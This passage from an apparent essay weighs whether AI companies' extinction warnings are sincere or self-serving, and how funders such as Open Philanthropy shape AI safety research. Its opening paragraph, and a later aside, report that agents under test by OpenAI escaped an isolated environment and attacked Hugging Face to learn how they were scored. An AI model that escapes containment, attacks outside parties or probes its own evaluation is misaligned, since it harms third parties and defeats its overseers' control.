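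Part of this argument became less reassuring in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, summarises an outside investigation in which METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them. The attack happened whether or not those agents reflected on their impulses, so a system can be dangerous without agency in Crary's demanding sense. The incident does not show that AI will trigger the runaway self-improvement she doubts.

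The claim that safety researchers seldom ask whether AGI is wanted is only partly fair, since MIRI campaigns to halt progress towards superhuman AI. Some of the sharpest criticism has also come from scholars of existential risk. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) draws on two of them, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who describe a "techno-utopian approach" that dominates their field. Grba cites them on how strongly experts disagree about the evidence that AI poses any existential risk. He is scathing about the field but accepts that it is not monolithic.

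### Hype, distraction and capture

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three commercial explanations for AI warnings. The first is hype, meaning that the warnings are a form of advertising. The second is distraction, because a newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about plagiarism or water use. The third, which he says is the most popular, is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. On this account, if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, perhaps only a few large companies should be allowed to build it.

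In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry to argue that warnings of existential risk are a distraction. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril says that AI executives have found a new method, drawing attention to enormous future harms rather than casting doubt on present ones. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

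Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. Musk announced xAI four months later. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating that warning and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely saw how well the message worked and carried on with it.

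His version is hard to refute because it doesn't assume a conspiracy, but it doesn't fit the outcome well. The EU adopted the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents. Those duties fall on the companies that the warnings supposedly protected. The March letter also came from the Future of Life Institute, not from an AI company, although Tallinn's investments link the institute to the industry. A critic can still say that lawmakers would have gone further on discrimination if they had heard less about extinction, but nobody can check that directly.

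AI experts don't appear to divide neatly into people who worry about future catastrophe and people who worry about present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from around the world over three rounds in late 2025. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Five risks stayed above that level when the experts assumed some practical countermeasures. These included weapons and cyberattacks, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The study's threshold for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction, so these figures don't estimate the chance of extinction. Budgets might still favour one set of risks, because donors who worry about both may fund only one.

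The capture charge makes economic sense because a large company could favour a safety law for its effect on smaller rivals, whatever it thought about safety. If complying with the law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, while a start-up might close.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, brought this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had written in an essay that AI is more like something grown than something made, and that its makers do not fully understand it. On X, Sacks accused him of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for some of Anthropic's competitors and for those in the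 White House who want faster AI development. After years of covering companies, he judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking. That is one reporter's impression, but the quoted part of Sacks's accusation offers no evidence about Clark's beliefs either.

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a milder version of the charge that is harder to answer. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published in November 2026, he says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable. They spend huge sums on models, while cheaper open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, are catching up. Mozilla put the gap between the best closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four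 months. Von Thun fears that governments will let the leading companies form "a safety cartel".

Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, questions the timing of the companies' calls to slow down, which came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same summer, which may also explain the timing. The price competition and the attack came within a few months, so the dates can't show which influenced the companies more.

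A concern can suit a company's commercial interests and still be correct. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals of harmful requests, and that misuse is hard to prevent once the altered model is public. She thinks the dangers of doing so outweigh the benefits to security research. Her view suits OpenAI commercially, but she is employed by a university. Von Thun, who does not want less regulation, thinks public authorities should decide what counts as safe and points to the AI Act as a start.

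### Lovely's reply and Alexander's

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, tested the marketing theory in late 2024 by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He reasoned that if warnings of extinction served the industry, the biggest firms would make them often. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta had also fought California's Senate Bill 1047, the first serious American attempt at binding safety rules for advanced AI.

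Lovely found that even the worried executives had become more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but by November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go. If the warnings were hype, they would be expected to grow louder as the companies needed more money.

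This argument works well against the idea of an industry-wide plot but less well against Sacks's charge, which concerned a single company. Nvidia sells chips to every developer, so it would lose customers if a licensing system reduced the number of developers. It would therefore have reason to stay silent about extinction even if OpenAI or Anthropic were hoping for such a system. OpenAI's opposition to the California bill is harder to reconcile with that hope. A critic would have to identify a different law that OpenAI wanted.

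The trend that Lovely described has also reversed. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman agreed. Anthropic listed its shares two months later. Lovely had already conceded that OpenAI had probably benefited most from hype about danger, although he guessed that Altman had believed what he was saying in 2015.

Alexander was much less tentative when he replied to the new round of suspicion in October 2026. He called all three commercial stories "clearly false", arguing that experts without company ties are just as worried, that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

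The argument from the leaders' records is the best of the three, because people who feared AI in 2013 can't have made up that fear to support a share price in 2026. Alexander reproduces a debate about superintelligence between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others from October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he had any business in AI. Altman's warning came ten months before he co-founded OpenAI.

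They could still have kept repeating the warning for new reasons, and Altman's record is more awkward. In the same month as his warning, he wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He was soon running a company that he presumably counted among the good guys. The early statements that help clear these men of lying also support a charge of recklessness. Torres quotes several of them to argue that the men knew the danger and built the technology anyway.

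A company that tells the public its product could kill them invites strict laws, lawsuits and nervous customers, so fear might be a foolish marketing strategy. But people sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and Kayser-Bril believes this one worked. This objection counts more against the claim that executives secretly planned the campaign than against the claim that they fell into a habit because journalists kept printing what they said.

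Alexander cites individual outside experts and a survey as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, turned to warning the public in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but in the same passage he mentions that Hinton had to quit Google to speak out, so the description fits Bengio better.

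Others on his list gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably forgoing millions. Their willingness to lose so much money is strong evidence that they were sincere, because people who issue warnings as marketing expect to profit from them.

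Alexander also cites Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit, but Christiano's example is weaker evidence of independence. Christiano remains alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". But Alexander's essay includes a 2017 interview in which Amodei describes OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano, and mentions a paper they wrote together. Because the outside expert and the company chief once worked together, their agreement counts for less than it would between strangers.

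### Who answered the survey

A survey of researchers not chosen for their opinions could largely avoid that problem. Alexander relies on one from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. They emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

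The key question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The team put the question in three versions, and 1,489 people answered one of them. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Alexander's "over half" is therefore correct, though only just, and it refers to extinction or disempowerment, not extinction alone.

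The figures have risen. The median was 5% in an October 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that result with the views of the audience at a Harvard event, whose median was about 50%. The questions differed slightly and two eventful years had passed, but the gap also shows how far a self-selected audience can differ from a profession.

Self-selection might have affected the AI Impacts survey too, because nine in ten of those invited did not reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26%, which would still mean that about a quarter of the profession was seriously worried. A threefold difference seems implausible, because the survey was presented as being about AI progress, not doom. The team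 also checked the 2023 round for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

The wording of a question probably matters more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round for framing its questions around extinction, and pointed to effective altruism's influence on the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that framing affects answers, and says the group therefore asks about several topics in more than one way. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question.

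Framing had a far larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. In the 2024 round, respondents put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the team asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 56 years later, in 2098, though the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Critics such as Crary are therefore wrong if they think only transhumanists expect transformative AI, but they are right that nobody has a firm basis for saying when it will come.

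The survey does not establish that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, but company researchers publish at the same venues, and neither he nor Portfolio gives separate results for universities and industry. The survey team thinks staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The survey is therefore useful as evidence about everyone else, whose concern can't be explained by a salary from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it includes too few insiders for a comparison.

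Statements by insiders don't supply the missing evidence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, has released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits it found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advises viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

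The survey is an answer to the claim that the warnings are only a sales pitch. For that claim to be true, hundreds of researchers would have to have adopted the companies' marketing as their own opinion and repeated it in a survey that wasn't promoting any product. The researchers do have a stake in believing AI is powerful, because people who have spent their careers on it may like to think so. That would raise their estimates of its importance, but it is less clear why it would make them think AI might end badly.

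### Sincere belief and self-serving judgement

Even if Alexander is right that the leaders of AI companies mean what they say, their judgement could be biased, because sincere people choose their colleagues and tend to think well of their own projects.

Nanda says that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, another interviewee, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Each choice is reasonable, but together such choices change who remains at a company. A company might hire 100 researchers who all fear AI equally, only half of whom think that building it carefully makes the world safer. If the other half resign, this selection effect leaves a staff who all believe in the company's strategy, although nobody has changed their mind and no manager has pressured anyone. An outsider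 who polled the remaining staff would find sincere and unanimous support but learn very little from it.

Sincere believers can also be lenient towards themselves. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists three reasons why people who fear AI go on building it. They think the benefits are worth the risk, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and that less responsible rivals will get there first if they stop. All three reasons might be true, but they also justify what the company would do anyway if it only wanted to make money. Irving thinks the companies overstate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and says they could simply stop on their own.

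In a debate that Albergotti describes, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but said this made matters worse, because a safety-minded company that builds AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

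One way to judge a sincere adviser with a stake in the outcome is to ask whom the advice would hurt. A general slowdown would restrain OpenAI and Anthropic along with everyone else, at least if they observed it. Limits on China's access to advanced chips, which OpenAI reportedly supports, would restrain its competitors. The same fear could motivate both proposals, but the one that doesn't restrain the company needs more support from people outside it. The test is imperfect because a company with a lead might gain from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position, which is close to what von Thun means by a cartel.

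### The stakes of those who dismiss the risks

Sacks and his allies seldom apply the argument from interest to their own side, though it fits there at least as well. The super PAC Leading the Future, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. It launched in August 2025 with more than $140 million. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

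The fund spent $8.16 million against one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. That is more than five times what it spent for or against anyone else. If regulation would reduce the value of their shares, these donors have a financial reason to think the dangers exaggerated. Their interest is also clearer than Amodei's. It is debatable whether talk of extinction raises or lowers Anthropic's value, but an investor who says that AI needs no new rules is nearly always taking a position that matches his financial interest.

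Opponents of regulation have also used fear. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, paid social media influencers to portray Chinese AI as a threat, according to Wired. In June 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, linked Build American AI to fake accounts, including that of a supposed AI critic who joked about violence against the technology. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

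Brockman's donations make it hard to attribute a single motive to a company. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement on extinction and later agreed that AI development should slow, while Brockman paid to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate it. A recollection in Alexander's essay suggests that motives at OpenAI were already mixed in 2017. When OpenAI's ethics adviser presented a plan to avoid a dangerous arms race, Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

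The academic sceptics Crary, Gebru and Torres aren't defending AI investments, and their argument would, if anything, cost AI companies money. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is not worried about extinction and runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. But his view is much older than the company. He was already a leading researcher at Facebook in 2014, when Zuckerberg brought in several of his scientists to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. So LeCun didn't invent his confidence to suit his company, for the same reason that Amodei didn't invent his fears to suit Anthropic, and their records don't show which of them is right about AI.

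## How grantmakers shape the field by choosing whom to fund

The selection effect that shapes a company's staff can also work through grants. A funder can shift the views of a field by paying for more work from people who already hold the view it prefers, and those researchers can truthfully say that they held it before they were funded. The effect can serve a funder's financial interests or its commitment to a belief equally well.

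### How drug companies picked their researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how selection of this kind misled cardiologists. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so doctors hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the common drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged a drug by whether patients survived. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the heartbeat became steadier, which they could measure in days or weeks, while measuring survival took years.

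Drug companies preferred the quick, cheap test and funded the people who used it. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and became influential. His views on method were the same as before he took the money. In time even researchers without company funding adopted the quick test. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Many of the company-funded researchers helped lead the trial, so it is hard to believe that they had simply sold out.

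A sceptic could still suspect that the money had influenced them unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer simulation in which funding cannot affect what any researcher thinks. It has 20 researchers and two options, a drug that succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each researcher runs trials of whichever option they currently think is better. Some can run only 50 trials a round and others up to 100.
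2. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. There is a 2% chance that one researcher, picked at random, leaves. A newcomer with random beliefs takes the empty place and copies the method of someone already there. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy that researcher.

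The researchers measure success in different ways, so the same drug may seem to succeed 52% of the time by one method and 41% by another. The drug's true success rate is 45%. A drug company then pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 a round, by any researcher whose method puts the rate above 48%.

Company funding made the group much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments reduced the chance further. This happened because funded researchers add more data to the common pool and train more of the newcomers. Some of them may even find the drug worse than no treatment, since 48% is less than 50%. When everyone used the same method, though, the company had nobody to favour, so its money could not bias the group.

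The simulation leaves out several things that protect real sciences. Its researchers take each other's results at face value and never abandon a bad method, and no large trial settles the matter. It also shows that money isn't the only danger, because when methods varied enough, the group often chose the wrong option without any company funding.

Holman and Bruner's most surprising result is that an independent funder can amplify a company's choice of whom to fund. They added a public agency to their model that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who can run 60 alone and 20 more with company money qualifies, while a colleague who runs 70 without help does not. The group does worse than it would if the agency ignored company-funded trials when deciding whom to support. The same could happen in AI safety if a government or an older foundation funded the groups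 with the longest publication lists, because existing donors would have helped determine which groups those were.

### What unequal renewals do over five years

Suppose a field has 100 research teams. Half of them think AI companies can make their systems safe through careful testing, and the other half think the companies should stop. A single funder pays for all the teams, and each year it renews 90% of the grants to the first group and 60% of those to the second. New teams replace the ones that close and, because they learn from the survivors, split between the two views in the same proportion.

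After the first renewals, 45 teams remain in the favoured group and 30 in the other. The 25 new teams split 15 to 10, bringing the totals to 60 and 40. The ratio between the groups grows by a factor of 1.5 (0.9/0.6) each year. After five years it is about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵), and the favoured group makes up 88% of the field, even though no team has changed its mind.

The speed depends on the assumptions, and the table varies them one at a time.

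| Assumption | Favoured share after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals of 90% and 60%, new teams resemble the survivors | 60% | 88% |
| Same renewals, but new teams always split evenly | 58% | 73% |
| Funder supports only 40% of each group, and other funders renew 75% of both | 54% | 69% |
| Renewals of 90% and 85%, new teams resemble the survivors | 51% | 57% |

In the second case, the favoured share levels off at 80% because a steady supply of newcomers from outside keeps the other view alive. The third case is the closest to AI safety if Coefficient Giving does supply 30–40% of the money. A funder of that size could shift the field considerably towards the view it favours, but only if the other donors did not favour the opposite view.

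Good grantmaking could produce the same numbers. If the second group's research were worse, the funder should renew fewer of its grants, and the field would improve as that group shrank. A critic therefore has to show that the funder favoured an outlook over good work, not just that one outlook has become more common.

### A field that trains its own successors

AI safety fits the conditions of Holman and Bruner's model fairly well. Its researchers disagree about methods, and most newcomers learn from people in the field. Transformer reports that a close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of the training. They support MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Whoever chooses the mentors has a good deal of influence over which methods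 the next generation will use.

Researchers also publish within the community. Many post their findings first on the web forum LessWrong or its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Writers have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and its moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual machine-learning venues. One answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

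There are good reasons to work this way. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Hiring a friend of a colleague also saves time. But outsiders with different methods will find it harder to get in, which makes the field more like the first row of the table than the second.

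Critics say that funders created a fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in a neighbouring field, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". Researchers in that neighbouring field complain that the newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods. Yet Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own work on the subject in late 2025, so the fashion did not keep everyone working on it. Companies also run large safety teams whose research topics are not chosen by grantmakers.

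### What grantees and grantmakers say

The model shows that selection could bias AI safety research. People mostly rely on testimony from grant applicants and grantmakers to find out whether it has.

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, and says it can no longer get Open Philanthropy's support. He has listed more than a dozen people and organisations that shaped the field, including Bostrom and MIRI, and claimed that none of them could get money for the work they consider most important. He says the funder gradually gives less to grantees who annoy it, until they infer what is expected of them, without anyone telling them what to say. He admitted that part of this was speculation and that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had directly or indirectly supported nearly everyone on his list. He also thought of at least one comparable person who could still get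 a grant.

Habryka's account gives only limited support to the charge that funders protect Anthropic. He thought that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, particularly for anyone who said it was harming the world or ought to stop, but that mixing praise with blame was safe. Criticising OpenAI had become fairly safe, because Open Philanthropy had little goodwill left there to protect after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. His main complaint was that Open Philanthropy avoided anything controversial or right of centre that might embarrass Moskovitz, whom he described as active in the Democratic Party. If he is right, the main donor selects by outlook, but largely for reasons unrelated to shares in AI companies.

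Another commentator, more comfortable with political compromise, claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. He expected the funder to reply that these people were too inexperienced. He also suspected that the 2023 statement on extinction would not have happened if Hendrycks had been deeper inside the funder's circle. But Hendrycks's organisation depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money when it published the statement.

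Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has written that many effective altruist institutions do not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with AI companies. This is closer to the henhouse objection, since it would mean that funders limit what they pay for to keep their access to the companies.

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, puts more of the blame on grantmakers' tastes. He counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and about four research-minded people for every political advocate on the teams that award the grants. He looked up the AI safety staff of the five main institutional funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He says these staff judge most governance applications informally, so they may unknowingly favour work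 that resembles their own.

Green-Lowe had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn them. A malaria donor can likewise check whether infections fell, but no one can yet check which policy paper helped to prevent a catastrophe. Without that feedback, a grantmaker's mistaken preference could last for years. Green-Lowe has an interest too, because his group depended on such donors and he complains that they never told him what results they expected. But he sent his criticisms to all five funders before publishing them, and says his main point still holds after their corrections.

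People who have lost funding can report what they think they must avoid saying. They can't easily tell whether a funder disliked their opinions or thought their work was poor, and they have reason to prefer the first explanation. Current grantees may know more, but talking could put their funding at risk.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on grants for AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, answered the doubters with a colleague's list of about 30 examples of staff and grantees publicly criticising AI companies. The list included a critique of Anthropic's interpretability research. Several grantees had also graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and others had signed an open letter demanding that AI company staff be free to warn the public. After a reader questioned the list, Muehlhauser agreed that two of the writers on it worked for a publication that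 Open Philanthropy had never funded.

His examples disprove any claim that grantees never criticise the companies, but they don't show how many others kept quiet or what happened to the critics' grants afterwards. To find out whether criticism affected funding, one would need to compare renewal rates for grantees who had criticised a company and similar grantees who had not, and neither side produced those figures.

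Muehlhauser thinks that superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, and he wants people who believe this to argue it loudly. He also thinks that most practical progress has come from people working for years behind the scenes, on such things as company safety policies and export controls. A grantmaker who believes that will fund more quiet insiders than campaigners, even if he fears AI as much as the campaigners do and doesn't want to protect any company. His funding could still lead to much the same result that Elmore describes.

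Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, and that Good Ventures and other donors decided whether to fund them. Good Ventures had said that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser called these limits fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed, and said that his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He thought that millions of dollars were available but promising applicants were scarce. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied around 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so other donors could not make up for its refusals. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, especially for his own team, and the critic conceded that the share in AI governance might be substantially lower.

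The two men agree that a donor's preferences rule out some projects, but disagree about how much this matters. Open Philanthropy could reduce the harm by publishing what its donors will not fund, so that other donors know which gaps to fill.

Trying to avoid a conflict of interest can still increase the main funder's influence. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because he is married to one of its senior AI advisers. METR, which began as a project of the center, also tried to avoid that money. Habryka says the two groups then took up a very large share of the money available from other funders, which left other organisations more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

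### The fellows in Congress

Grantmakers can also influence who advises the government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to license AI developers. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

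Critics told Politico that the fellows were part of a network steering Washington's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict the companies now. Lazzaro went further, presenting the fellowships as a way for Silicon Valley to influence officials from inside government. By comparison, five large technology companies spent almost $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

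The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy incubated, runs the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, defended it in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Congress lacks people who understand the technology, so Horizon trains fellows for about ten weeks. The fellows and the offices then choose each other and decide what to work on. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses donations from anyone who seems to want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot, who once worked as an OpenAI contractor for a few months, added that former employees of AI companies are sometimes among those companies' sharpest critics.

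Horizon planned for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit, although the gift may have been meant to last several years. Horizon may well have worked as independently as Zwetsloot says, but it still depended heavily on the same donors for money.

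Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. "Industry" is misleading, because the main funder was Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy. They held Anthropic shares, but they also wanted policymakers to take the dangers of AI seriously, and these interests could conflict on a particular bill.

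There is little evidence that Horizon fellows changed any policy. One fellow supported export controls on advanced chips while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to a profile that Horizon published. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for such chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks may have wanted the bill anyway, since many people in Washington with no ties to effective altruism want to keep the best chips from China. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

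Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. This supports Muehlhauser's claim that Good Ventures pays for plenty of work with the American right, although training a Republican senator's staff is different from funding a conservative campaign.

Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and the offices choose their own fellows. The applicant pool could still be skewed if people who worry about transformative AI are more likely to hear of the programme and apply. Many fellows later take full-time jobs in government, so a modest imbalance in the early classes could last long after the grants end. Comparing the views of applicants, fellows and other congressional staff would show whether such an imbalance exists.

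### What Anthropic's donors might choose

In early 2026 a writer in the effective altruism movement argued that gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff would narrow AI safety research. Effective altruists had decided that AI safety was a priority and had gone to work at AI companies, where some became rich. They would now give to organisations they knew, including some that are supposed to check their employer. Without anyone having to arrange it, groups that test Anthropic's models or improve its safety policies would do well, while those that want the company to stop, such as PauseAI, would get little. Anthropic was worth $380 billion at the time, and about four times that when it listed on the stock market.

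The argument assumes that the donors will mostly agree, which the writer recognised as a weak point because some of Anthropic's employees might support its critics. The writer replied that the donors need only agree enough to shape their giving as a whole, and that colleagues who share friends, advisers and an interest in the share price probably will. A reader added that Anthropic had selected many of these people for their views before it paid them. The writer also accepted that money from governments and older foundations could dilute the effect, and did not know what conflict-of-interest rules the grantmakers had.

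To make the argument testable, the writer offered three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that recommend binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds large sums from government or other sources outside the industry.

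The writer promised to admit being wrong if more than half the field's money came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The first prediction is about where the money comes from, so it could come true even if the donors funded a wide range of work. The prediction and the test for being wrong could also both be met, if Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the money and sources outside the industry supplied 55%. The second prediction comes closest to measuring how grantmakers choose, but advocates of binding limits might grow slowly because their work was weak. Some Anthropic employees may also fund such advocacy out of loyalty to the company's position, now that Amodei has called for a slower pace. The third prediction depends on the fortunes of a single organisation, as the writer acknowledged.

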